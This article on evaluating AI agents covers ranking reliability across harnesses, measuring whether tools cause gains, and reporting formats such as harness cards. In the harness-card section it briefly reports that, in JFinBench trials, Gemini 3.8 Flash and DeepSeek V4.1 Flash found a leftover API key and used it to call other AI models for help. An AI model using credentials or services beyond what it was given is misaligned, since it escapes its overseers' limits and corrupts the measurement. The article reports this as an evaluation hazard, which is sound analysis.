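An evaluator with money for more attempts can spend it on more tasks, more runs or more harnesses. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, provide a formula for this choice. *Reliability* here measures how well the observed ranking would match the ranking over all similar tasks and harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. With t tasks and h harnesses, it is

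V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × harness)/h + V(rest)/(t × h)]

V(model) is the variance of the models' true averages. The next two terms are interactions, and the last covers everything else, including luck. Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by t, but not the interaction between model and harness.

Suppose the four variances are 4 for the model, 20 for model × task, 4 for model × harness and 80 for the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

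| Tasks | Harnesses | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.50 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.61 |

In this example, 100 attempts spread over four harnesses rank the models more reliably than any number of attempts in one harness. If the interaction between model and harness were close to zero, the extra harnesses would add little, and the evaluator should add tasks instead.

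Hardy and colleagues applied this method to 22 benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and Harbor-Index. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its harness, had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of models had reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. A leaderboard can therefore be an excellent guide for choosing a complete system even if it is a poor guide to which model is better.

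They also estimated how well the rankings from two randomly chosen harnesses would agree. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, so agreement on one benchmark does not reliably predict agreement on another.

These estimates are uncertain because so few models in the public data were run in more than one harness. For the programming benchmark USACO, for example, the data cover 13 models and two harnesses but only 14 pairings, so just one model ran in both. Bulut found the same gap in the SWE-bench Verified results. Hardy and colleagues partly fill it with statistical assumptions and data from other benchmarks, but these can't replace running the missing pairings.

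### When a locked harness gives a trustworthy ranking

Comparing models in a locked harness always shows which one scored higher in that harness on those tasks. Four conditions make it reasonable to draw broader conclusions from the result.

1. **The lead is large compared with the interaction and the noise.** Inkling came last in all three harnesses in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, at least 5.7 points behind in the closest case except OpenCode, where the gap was 4.8. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were within 2 points of each other and changed places. A locked harness would have been enough to identify the weakest model but not the strongest.

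2. **The harness leaves the important decisions to the model.** In the harness that performed every critical step itself in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

3. **Every model works properly in it.** In Harness-Bench, Kimi-K3 tied for third among the ten models in OpenCode, with 69.5, but came ninth in Claude Code, with 60.0. An evaluator who had locked Claude Code would have ranked it below the much weaker Qwen3.8-27B. Before accepting a low score, it is worth checking for invalid tool calls, missing answers and runs that hit a limit, and trying the model in another harness.

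4. **The claim covers similar harnesses and tasks.** The same study by *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* tested four harnesses supplied with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Changing between them moved one model's score by up to 26.7 points and altered the ranking, so a result from one of them would not have supported a general claim.

If the models are close, evaluators often don't need to run every model in every harness. Suppose an evaluator has ten models and 500 tasks. Running each model once in a single harness takes 5,000 attempts, and doing so in five harnesses takes 25,000. Running all ten in one harness and then only the three closest contenders in two others takes 8,000. The extra harnesses should differ in substance, for example in their tools or in how they manage the context, because near-copies would almost always give the same results. Each of the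 three contenders also needs at least two runs per harness, and repeating only their runs once brings the total to 12,500.

Testing every model in every harness is worthwhile when the evaluator wants to know how models and harnesses interact, or when people will use the ranking to choose models for many different harnesses. If the order of two models still changes from one harness to another after repeated runs, the evaluator should report which is better in each harness rather than name one overall winner.

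## Testing whether the tools caused the gain

A system can score higher with tools, and call them on every question, even if its correct answers don't depend on them. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* gives an example in which an image agent has to name the material of a glove in a photo of street food. The agent writes and runs Python code and answers correctly, but the code only redisplays the original photo, without cropping or enlarging it. A model without tools also answers correctly on the first attempt.

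The number of tool calls is a poor guide to how much the tools help. In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained the same vision-language model with two kinds of reward. The model used tools 98% of the time when the reward ignored the number of calls. When the reward also favored correct answers that took fewer calls, tool use fell to 2%, while accuracy on a set of chart questions rose from 51.0% to 54.1%.

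Better evidence comes from three tests, listed here in order of effort:

1. Run the same model on the same items with and without tools.
2. Compare which items the model solved in each run. This needs no new runs if the evaluator saved the result for every item.
3. Change what the tool returns and see what happens to the answers. Each change needs another run.

### What paired runs measure

The difference between paired runs is the effect of making the tools available, which can differ from the effect of the tools' output. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 simple questions, first without tools and then with a tool that was related to the topic but couldn't answer the question. For example, a model had to say which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather, and its tool could only look up the current weather. Across all six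 models, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Correct without tools (%) | Correct with an unneeded tool (%) | Questions on which it called the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 |

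Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 76 points but rarely called the tool. When the tool was unavailable, the model correctly identified an anemometer. When it was available, the model replied that it could only provide weather information. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 points, so the model still had the knowledge. An evaluator therefore can't explain a change in score from tool calls alone. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the tools couldn't answer, so these losses don't mean that tools usually do harm.

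A task can't show whether a tool's output is useful if the agent never calls the tool. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a candidate benchmark task on which an agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. For each task, evaluators should record whether the agent called the tool, whether the model could get the same information another way in the run without the tool, and whether both runs received the same information about the task. A run "without search" is not a clean baseline if the model can download web pages from a terminal.

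### How an unchanged total can hide gains and losses

A *solved set* is the items that a configuration answers correctly. In this invented example, a model answers eight questions with and without tools.

| Item | Without tools | With tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Kept |
| 2 | Right | Right | Kept |
| 3 | Right | Right | Kept |
| 4 | Right | Wrong | Lost |
| 5 | Right | Wrong | Lost |
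| 6 | Wrong | Right | Gained |
| 7 | Wrong | Right | Gained |
| 8 | Wrong | Wrong | Never solved |
| Total right | 5 | 5 | |

The totals suggest that the tools did nothing, but half of the answers changed. The difference in score depends only on the items that changed:

score with tools − score without tools = (gained − lost) ÷ number of items

Researchers also calculate two percentages from these counts. *Retention* is kept ÷ (kept + lost), the share of items solved without tools that the model still solves with them. *Overlap* is kept ÷ (kept + gained), the share of items solved with tools that the model also solves without them. Both are 60% here, but they differ whenever the model solves a different number of items with tools than without.

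Some answers change between any two runs. In Liu and Han's reruns, 13% of outcomes typically changed. An evaluator therefore needs to repeat the run without tools to see how many gains and losses occur by chance.

A quick check can also show whether the net gain might be due to chance. If tools made no difference, each changed item would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the gap between gains and losses would typically be about the square root of the number of changed items. With 30 gains and 19 losses, the gap is 11 and the square root of 49 is 7, so the result could plausibly be due to chance.

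### Items lost on a chemistry simulator

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) compares the sets of problems that models solved on a test of 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry. The answer to each question is a value that an agent can find by writing an input file for the simulator PHREEQC, running the simulation and reading the output. The table compares each model's direct answers with its answers as an agent with the simulator.

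| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Kept | Gained | Lost | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0 | 83.5 | 70 | 97 | 14 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 84.0 | 64 | 104 | 10 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 72.5 | 35 | 110 | 19 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5 | 54.0 | 31 | 77 | 24 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0 | 54.0 | 46 | 62 | 32 | 59.0 |

The simulator clearly caused most of the improvement. Asking the models to reason step by step without it changed their scores by no more than 8 points, even though four of the five wrote 29 to 141 times as many tokens. (The simulator also supplied the correct answers for the benchmark, so the scores measure how well agents operate PHREEQC, not how well PHREEQC matches real water.)

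The losses are harder to interpret because many of the questions that models got right only without tools may have been lucky guesses. Guessing among four options would give 25%, and the models scored only 27% to 42% without tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose option C 101 times, although C was correct for only 48 questions. Lucky guesses could therefore explain much of what the researchers interpret as agents trading some items for others when they gain tools.

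If so, an agent with tools should fail about as often on the questions it got right without them as on those it got wrong. The results were close to this. With tools, Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 14 of the 84 questions it had got right without them (16.7%) and on 19 of the 116 it had got wrong (16.4%). Only GPT-5.4 failed noticeably more often on the questions it had first got right (35% compared with 25%), and that difference could be due to chance. The retention column therefore mostly reflects each agent's accuracy with tools.

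To separate knowledge from lucky guesses, an evaluator can run the model without tools several times, reordering the answer options each time, and count an item as known only if the model gets it right in every run.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview's losses had a more obvious cause. It scored 40.5% with step-by-step reasoning but only 23.5% with the simulator, where it gave no answer to 150 of the 200 questions. The harness returned an outline of each simulation's output, and the model used up its 24 steps looking through the sections. When the harness instead put up to 100,000 characters of the output directly in the prompt, the score rose to 47.0%.

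Losses can also be rare. In Lin and Xu's comparison with 256 attempts per problem, the tool-using model alone produced a correct answer for 15.4% of the 512 problems, and the text-only model alone did so for 1.8%. The difference in training may have contributed to both figures.

Lin and Xu also prove that access to a tool can't reduce the set of strategies available to a model, because the model can always ignore the tool. Its score can still fall, though. The models Paturi and colleagues tested could have ignored the unneeded tool, but several stopped answering questions they had answered before.

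### Two image agents with their tools turned off

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* applies this kind of analysis to Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two open agents that write code to edit images or do calculations. The tests covered 15 benchmarks of photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics. The researchers compared each agent with two alternatives:

- The *tool-free agent* is the same model with a prompt that forbids it to write code.
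- The *Pure-Text Reasoner* is a separate model, which the researchers trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on data from the same source as DeepEyesV2's. Another model had first rewritten the solutions so that they didn't use tools.

Turning off the tools had no consistent effect. DeepEyesV2's score fell from 88.1% to 83.3% on the chart benchmark ChartQA but rose from 37.8% to 43.1% on the mathematics benchmark WeMath.

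Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the two alternatives. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. Combining the alternatives gives them two chances at each problem. According to the benchmark-level results, the tool-free agent alone solved about 85% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools and 91% of those that Thyme solved.

Thyme's overlap is high because it rarely used its tools. It called them on 804 questions, whereas DeepEyesV2 called its tools on 28,144 questions from the same benchmarks. Thyme solved almost 17,000 problems with tools available, so it must have solved at least 95% of them without calling a tool.

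The researchers also looked only at the questions on which an agent called a tool. Comparing the agent's answer with that of its tool-free version has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 (%) | Thyme (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3 | 71.3 |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0 | 20.3 |
| Right only with tools | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Right only without tools | 9.4 | 4.0 |

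DeepEyesV2 had about 2,600 gains and 2,600 losses, which almost exactly cancel. Thyme had about 36 gains and 32 losses. Benchmark scores varied by at most 1.3 points across repeated runs, but we can't tell from stable totals how many individual answers changed by chance.

A tool call can supply useful information even when the agent could have solved the problem without it. Another language model read the transcripts and picked out those in which a tool provided new, correct information that the agent used properly. The tool-free agent still solved 59.7% of the problems in those transcripts for DeepEyesV2 and 79.4% for Thyme.

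Finally, the researchers edited the transcripts before the agents gave their final answers. They either kept the tool call and emptied its result, or kept the result and deleted the call. The table gives DeepEyesV2's scores on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Call and result | Call only | Result only | Tool-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 88.1 | 87.1 | 80.2 | 83.3 |
| HRBench-8K (detailed photographs) | 72.3 | 70.9 | 68.8 | 71.1 |
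| MathVerse | 52.2 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 48.6 |
| WeMath | 37.8 | 36.2 | 29.9 | 43.1 |

Removing the result usually lowered scores less than removing the call. On ChartQA, the score fell by 1 point without the result and by almost 8 without the call. But a call contains the agent's code, which includes part of its reasoning. Without the call, nothing explains the result, which may be why scores with only the result are lower than scores without any tools. On MathVerse, removing the result lowered the score by about 4 points, so the interpreter's output probably did help there. Thyme's scores changed little with either edit, as expected for an agent that made so few calls.

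The study covers only two open agents, both built on small models. Neither was trained for a prompt that forbids code. This would probably lower the tool-free score and make the tools look more useful, so it can't explain why the measured benefit was so small. More likely, many of these questions don't require tools. The results therefore don't contradict the large gains from tools in tasks such as operating a simulator.

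### Removing questions that don't need tools

Before the test, evaluators can remove questions that a model can answer without tools. For *TIDE-Bench*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the small model Qwen3-4B without tools and kept the 500 hardest questions from each large dataset. Qwen3-4B had scored zero on all 500 kept from HotpotQA, a set of 7,405 questions that each require several facts.

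After using a run without tools to filter the questions, an evaluator needs a new run without tools as the baseline. Some failures in the first run were probably bad luck, so the same model might answer some of the remaining questions correctly on a second attempt, even without tools. If the second attempt had tools, the evaluator would mistake this improvement for a benefit of the tools.

### Separating the cost of the format from the value of the output

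Solved sets identify the answers that changed, but not which part of the tool loop changed them. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues use the name "tool-use tax" for the accuracy a model loses by working in a tool format. To measure it, they start with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and add one part of the loop at a time:

1. The prompt adopts the style of a tool-using agent, but the model has no tools.
2. The model can call tools, but they return only a placeholder.
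3. The tools work normally.

The table shows how each step changed accuracy, in percentage points. The questions came from GSM8K and HotpotQA, with distracting text added.

| Benchmark and model | Prompt style | Calls with a placeholder | Working tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | −33.4 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | −15.6 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | −14.1 |
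| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | −3.9 | −14.2 | +15.6 | −2.5 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | −1.4 | −0.8 | +1.6 | −0.6 |

On GSM8K, the first two steps lowered scores by 40 to 55 points, and a working calculator then added 21 to 28. The losses on HotpotQA were much smaller.

A placeholder can make both the loss and the gain look too large. A model that gets no useful reply may keep trying or give up, though it might have had no trouble with a working tool. If the placeholder causes an extra 10-point loss, the second step looks 10 points worse and the third 10 points better, so the total doesn't change.

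In another run, the researchers made the calculator return the correct final answer to the whole problem. GPT-4.1-mini then scored 82.2% on GSM8K, 8.5 points lower than with ordinary reasoning, so a better calculator could have closed only part of the gap.

The model could also solve many of the items it gained from a working tool by ordinary reasoning, including the 95% of GPT-4.1-mini's gains on GSM8K mentioned earlier. On HotpotQA, the same model solved only 57 questions with working tools that it had failed with the placeholder, but it failed 25 of those when using ordinary reasoning. Tools are more likely to be necessary for finding information than for simple arithmetic.

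### Empty tools and supplied reports

An *empty-tool control* keeps the tool loop but removes the information. In a *supplied-report control*, the evaluator puts the tool's output in the prompt, so the model has the information without having to request it. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used both controls to test six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Its empty tools always returned "no information".

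The next table gives the six models' average accuracy in four of the study's five domains. In the last two domains, the tools return only intermediate values, such as a row of a table, so there is no complete report to supply.

| Domain | Reasoning without tools (%) | Empty tools (%) | Working tools (%) | Supplied report (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 53.2 | 44.0 | 92.2 | 99.0 |
| Written music | 42.8 | 41.7 | 54.8 | 58.8 |
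| Financial tables | 70.3 | 44.7 | 53.0 | – |
| Mathematics | 77.3 | 64.8 | 67.7 | – |

For molecules, the gain came from the tools' output, because the same loop with tools that returned no information did worse than ordinary reasoning. Giving the models the report directly added another 7 points, so they lost some accuracy when they had to obtain it themselves.

Working tools lowered average accuracy by about 17 points on financial tables and 10 on mathematics. All six models did worse on the tables. On mathematics, four did worse, one stayed the same and one gained a point. Scores with empty tools were lower still, so the tools' output helped, but not enough to offset the accuracy lost to the loop. Part of that measured loss comes from the tools being empty, because four of the models kept calling them until they reached the call limit on 17% to 68% of the table questions.

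Tools can also lower accuracy by being wrong. The music tool identified the correct key for only 63% of the questions about keys. On those questions, models scored 4 to 10 points lower with the tools than when they answered directly.

In the fifth domain, questions about networks of connected points, tools raised average accuracy from 88% to about 94%.

### How wording affects the number of calls

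Modrzejewski and Radzikowski mainly wanted to know whether tools make comparisons between models more stable. They asked every question in five wordings, none of which mentioned tools. For two models, the *wording spread* is the range of the gap between their scores across the five wordings. If A leads B by 10 points with one wording and trails by 7 with another, and the other gaps fall between these, the spread is 17 points, or 0.17.

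For molecules, the median spread across wordings was 0.17 when models called the tools themselves and 0.02 when the prompt included the report. The tools' output was the same for every wording, so the spread came mainly from whether models requested it. For example, when asked to count the heavy atoms in a molecule, Qwen3-8B called the right tool and answered correctly with four of the five wordings. With the fifth, it tried to count them in prose, ran out of tokens and got the answer wrong.

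A simple formula connects a model's score to how often it calls tools:

accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀)

Here c is the share of questions on which the model calls a tool at least once, a₁ is its accuracy on those questions, and a₀ is its accuracy on the rest.

Suppose a model is right on 98% of the questions on which it calls a tool and 45% of the others. If one prompt wording leads it to call a tool on 90% of questions, its accuracy is 45 + 0.9 × 53 = 92.7%. If another wording lowers the share of questions with tool calls to 50%, its accuracy falls to 71.5%. Another model that scores 85% with both wordings would trail by 7.7 points in the first case and lead by 13.5 in the second, although neither the models nor the tools have changed.

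Often a₀ and a₁ change too. The researchers then divide the change in accuracy using the Shapley rule, which earlier divided a lead between models and tools. The part due to call frequency is

½ × (c − c\*) × [(a₁ − a₀) + (a₁\* − a₀\*)]

where the stars mark the model's values across all the wordings. Suppose these are c\* = 70%, a₁\* = 98% and a₀\* = 45%, which gives an accuracy of 82.1%. With one particular wording, c is 50%, a₁ is still 98% and a₀ is 55%, so accuracy is 76.5%. The formula attributes ½ × (−0.2) × (43 + 53) = −9.6 points to fewer calls. Better answers without a call account for the other +4.0 points, and together they make up the total change of −5.6.

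On molecule tasks, changes in how often models called tools accounted for 94% of the variation in the gaps between models. They accounted for 6% on table tasks and 7% on mathematics tasks, where choosing the right tool and combining its results could matter more than whether the model called a tool at all.

The gap a₁ − a₀ does not measure the benefit of calling a tool, because the questions on which a model calls the tool may differ in kind from those it answers without it. If the model calls the tool only on hard questions, a₁ could be lower than a₀ even though every call helps.

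The effect of wording also depends on the harness. In the main experiment, models wrote their tool calls as plain text, and 10 of 12 comparisons between models on molecule questions were more sensitive to wording with tools than when the models answered directly. When three models used their built-in format for tool calls instead, they called a tool on every molecule question, and none of the 12 comparisons showed this extra sensitivity. But on mathematics, Qwen3-8B still called a tool on 24% to 84% of questions, depending on the wording. The study did not include leading commercial models, so it doesn't establish how sensitive they are.

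### Replacing the tool's answer with a wrong one

If a model's answer changes when the tool returns something false, the answer depends on the tool. The model may still not need the tool, since it might repeat a wrong sum from a calculator even though it could have done the addition correctly by itself.

Runs in which the model never receives the false output need careful handling. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) paired normal and corrupted runs by task and counted all of them when measuring success. To study how agents reacted to false information, it included only the runs in which the agent received it. Measuring success on only those runs could mislead, because an agent may be more likely to call the tool on some kinds of tasks than on others.

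The false output also has to be the same in every run. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) chose in advance what to corrupt in the results of web searches, subagents and code. It repeated the main tests three times because other parts of a run can still vary.

A similar test changes the data that a working tool returns. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers altered patients' records and let six models read them through a tool. Each model called the tool an average of 7.0 to 8.3 times per case. Five models scored 2.5 to 20.3 points higher at responding to the changes with the tool than without it. GPT-5.4 looked up the same sections, but its score stayed at 5.0%. It usually failed to act on the new information it had retrieved, which researchers could not have detected from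 the record of its calls.

### Interpreting the controls together

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Empty and working tools score about the same, and both beat free reasoning | The prompt or the extra steps caused the gain |
| Working tools beat empty tools but not free reasoning | The output helps, but the loop costs more than it adds |
| The supplied report beats working tools | The model often fails to obtain the right output |
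| The supplied report does no better than free reasoning | The output adds little, or the model can't use it |
| Answers follow a false output | The model relies on the tool, but may not need it |

For 200 questions, two runs with tools and two without take 800 attempts, and one run with each of the first two controls adds 400. An evaluator can compare the first four runs before deciding whether to run the controls. If the sets of questions solved with and without tools differ no more than the sets solved in two runs of the same setup, there is no detectable effect to explain.

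## Reporting results for each tool configuration

Readers can check a claim about tools only if the evaluator publishes the scores behind it. The clearest format has one row per configuration, including runs without tools. The next table uses this format for part of the grid by Zhang and colleagues, and lists each run's score on the 100 software tasks and the cost of each pairing.

| Model | Harness | First run (%) | Second run (%) | Cost | Tokens |
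|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No tools | Not run | Not run | | |
| GPT-5.4 | Minimal | 55 | 55 | $34.19 | 18.9 million |
| GPT-5.4 | Full | 64 | 63 | $23.05 | 10.0 million |
| GLM-5.1 | No tools | Not run | Not run | | |
| GLM-5.1 | Minimal | 52 | 53 | $12.54 | 29.7 million |
| GLM-5.1 | Full | 66 | 65 | $21.39 | 24.5 million |

The full harness cut GPT-5.4's cost by a third but raised GLM-5.1's by 71%, so a single cost figure per harness would mislead users of at least one model. Total tokens are no substitute for cost either, since GLM-5.1 used fewer tokens in the full harness and still cost more.

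The "not run" entries mean that no score exists. A blank or a dash could also mean that the configuration is impossible, that the run crashed, or that the evaluator has a score but didn't publish it. Each of these cases needs its own label. If the evaluator counted a crashed run as zero, the table should give the zero and the reason.

### The harness card

Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a *harness card*, which describes the harness under seven headings, because readers can't tell what a harness does from a label such as "full". The table lists the minimum they ask for and part of their own example, which describes the full harness.

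| Heading | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, its access to files and the network, limits on steps and time, and how the evaluation starts | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | The tools, how the harness describes and selects them, their error messages, which errors lead to a retry, and whether the model can see each tool | Tools relevant to the task, short descriptions, structured error messages |
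| Context | Size limit, order of the contents, summaries, retrieval, lasting memory and caching | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, retrieval of the five most relevant earlier steps |
| Scheduling | The agent loop, when it stops, and its rules for retrying, asking for help, delegating and undoing steps | Three attempts with growing pauses, return to one of the last three checkpoints |
| Observability | Which logs and checkpoints the evaluator keeps, and whether others can examine failures afterwards | Full logs, last ten checkpoints |
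| Verification | How the harness reads and checks outputs, including self-checks, tests and detection of anomalies | Self-check at each step, full check of outputs, detection of anomalies |
| Governance | Permissions, blocked actions, limits on side effects, handling of passwords and keys, and points where a person must approve | A list of permitted tools |

The Governance entry is relevant to a benchmark score because a key left in the agent's environment can act as an extra tool. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) describes early trials of a benchmark of Japanese financial exams in which the researchers had mistakenly left a key that gave access to other AI models. On a tax question whose image was missing, Gemini 3.8 Flash found the key and made 59 calls, including 33 asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve the problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made eight calls, mainly to have Gemini models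 read images. The researchers excluded these trials from their results.

The example card doesn't meet its own standard, because "tools relevant to the task" could describe many different tool sets and the card omits whether the agent had network access. A longer specification in the same paper covers far more settings but doesn't name the tools either. Evaluators who use the card should attach the complete tool list, with versions and descriptions. They also need to add the model's exact version and reasoning effort, because the card covers only the harness.

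When two harnesses differ in several ways, their cards can't show which difference changed the score. The minimal and full harnesses, for example, differ under every heading except execution settings, so the cause of GLM-5.1's 13-point gain is unclear from the cards. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing one part of the harness at a time. They also propose measuring how often a run recovers from an error within a set number of steps, how much relevant material stays in the context, and how long a correction takes to reach the model. They did not calculate these measures for their own experiment.

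### Paired scores on the same questions

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra and microscope images. Eleven of the models also answered the questions with tools, and all eleven scored higher that way. Gemini 4 Argon could search the web, and the other ten could also run code.

The study also reports how many answers changed. A language model read the transcripts of these answers to judge whether a tool had contributed meaningfully to the change, and experts reviewed its judgements. The table shows five of the evaluated models.

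| Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gained | Lost | Gains traced to tools | Losses traced to tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9 | 56.1 | 58 | 45 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7 | 53.8 | 53 | 52 | 42 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2 | 54.5 | 64 | 50 | 48 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.3 | 48.9 | 127 | 42 | 103 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 36.6 | 45.5 | 174 | 95 | 122 | 42 |

The counts of gained and lost answers make the uncertainty much smaller. With n questions, the standard error of the gain from tools is

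√[gained + lost − (gained − lost)²/n] ÷ n

For GPT-6 Astra this is √105 ÷ 1,116, or about 0.9 points, so the 95% interval is the measured gain of 0.1 points plus or minus 1.8. A reader with only the two percentages would have to treat the runs as unrelated samples, and the interval would be plus or minus 4.1 points. Publishing two extra counts more than halves it. (Neither interval covers other differences between the runs.)

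The gains of all three leading models could be due to chance. Han and colleagues report in their abstract that tools raised the best accuracy to 56.1%, Gemini 4 Argon's score. But they traced only four of the questions it gained and one of those it lost to search, a net gain of three questions, or 0.3 points.

For GPT-6 Astra, the reviewers attributed a net gain of 22 questions to tools. The remaining changes were 11 gains and 32 losses, a net loss of 21 that cancelled almost all of that gain. The imbalance between those 11 gains and 32 losses is too large to be due to chance alone. Something else in the run with tools may have lowered the score, or the reviewers may have attributed gains to tools more readily than losses.

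The runs with and without tools used the same questions, but other conditions sometimes differed. Han and colleagues left limits on output and tool calls to the providers, and some models ran through different interfaces in the two runs. Qwen3.8 Flash had the largest gain in the study, 99 questions (8.9 points), when compared with its run on the main leaderboard. Compared with another run without tools, it gained 79 questions (7.1 points).

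The GPT-5.5 result has a similar problem. Its row label indicates very high reasoning effort, but the file behind its no-tool score, with 461 correct answers, is identical to one whose name includes "no effort". Using another file, which has 477 correct answers, would reduce the gain from tools from 7.6 points to 6.2. Han and colleagues disclose all this in their supplement, so readers can make the correction themselves. They also released the answers and marks for 1,049 of the questions, which lets others compare the sets of questions solved.

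### Taking the best of several harnesses

JFinBench has 321 questions from six Japanese exams held in 2026, in subjects such as accounting and tax. Sugiura and colleagues tested 12 models both without tools and with a terminal and web access. With tools, each model ran in two common harnesses, Terminus-2 and mini-SWE-agent, and also in its developer's own harness if the researchers' testing software supported it. The main table reports only each model's best result with tools, but an appendix gives the results for every harness. The next table shows eight of the models. Each score is the average of three runs.

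| Model | No tools | Terminus-2 | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 91.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6 | 97.3 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 | Not run |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 43.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 58.2 | 70.1 | 65.0 | 75.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.7 | 87.6 | 77.0 | Not run |
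| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 50.9 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 75.8 |

Sugiura and colleagues' conclusion that tools raise every model's score holds only for each model's best result with tools. On these exams, Claude Fable 5 scored 3.9 points lower in Claude Code than without tools, and Kimi K2.6 scored 15.2 points lower in Kimi Code.

Keeping the best score also inflates the results, even when the harnesses are equally good. Suppose a model's true score is the same in every harness, and the measured scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of two scores will then be about 1.7 points (0.56 standard deviations) too high on average, and the best of three about 2.5 points (0.85 standard deviations). A model tested in three harnesses therefore gains roughly 0.8 points over one tested in two.

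JFinBench averages three runs, which removes much of the chance variation, so most of the larger differences between harnesses are probably real. But ten of the 12 models were run in a third harness, which favours them because it can raise a model's best score but never lower it. It raised the best scores of four models: Kimi K3.1 Pro by 0.8 points, Kimi K3 by 0.9, MiMo-V2.6-Flash by 2.6 and Mistral Large 4 by 5.0. DeepSeek and GLM were run only in the two harnesses common to all models. If only those two harnesses were counted, Kimi K2.6 would rank tenth instead of last.

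Choosing each model's best harness also increases the measured benefit of tools. The average gain across all 12 models is 15.3 points with the best harness, compared with 13.3 with Terminus-2. Because the no-tool score comes from a single set-up, the larger figure compares the best of several tool scores with a single no-tool score.

Part of the gain may also come from no-tool runs that were cut off. Without tools, five models (GLM 5.3 Flash, Mistral Large 4, Qwen3.8 Flash and the two MiMo models) sometimes reached the output limit of 131,072 tokens while still reasoning and gave no answer. Four of these models had the four largest gains from tools. They also had a lot of room to improve, so the study can't show how much the cut-offs mattered.

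To rank models, an evaluator can use their scores from one common harness and list the scores from other harnesses beside them. To show what each model can do in a well-chosen harness, the evaluator should choose each model's harness using questions outside the test, such as last year's exams, and try the same number of harnesses for every model.

### Showing which combinations are missing

In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) tested whether specialised tools help an agent that already has general ones. They gave agents two hours to write a program that predicts faults or wear in industrial equipment, then ran the program on machines the agents had not seen. Every agent had Python, a terminal and internet access. The researchers tried seven toolkits in 15 trials and compared each result with the same agent's score without the toolkit. A score of 100 means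 no errors, and 0 means the program did no better than a fixed baseline.

They published the trials as a list. Arranging them as a grid reveals the gaps. The numbers are changes in score.

| Toolkit | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's maintenance instructions | −2.4, −0.8, −0.8 | −3.2 | Not run | Not run |
| tsfresh (features of time series) | +1.2 | −4.8 | Not run | Not run |
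| Maintenance server | −1.0 | +3.1 | Not run | Not run |
| PyOD (detection of anomalies) | +2.2 | −2.3 | Not run | Not run |
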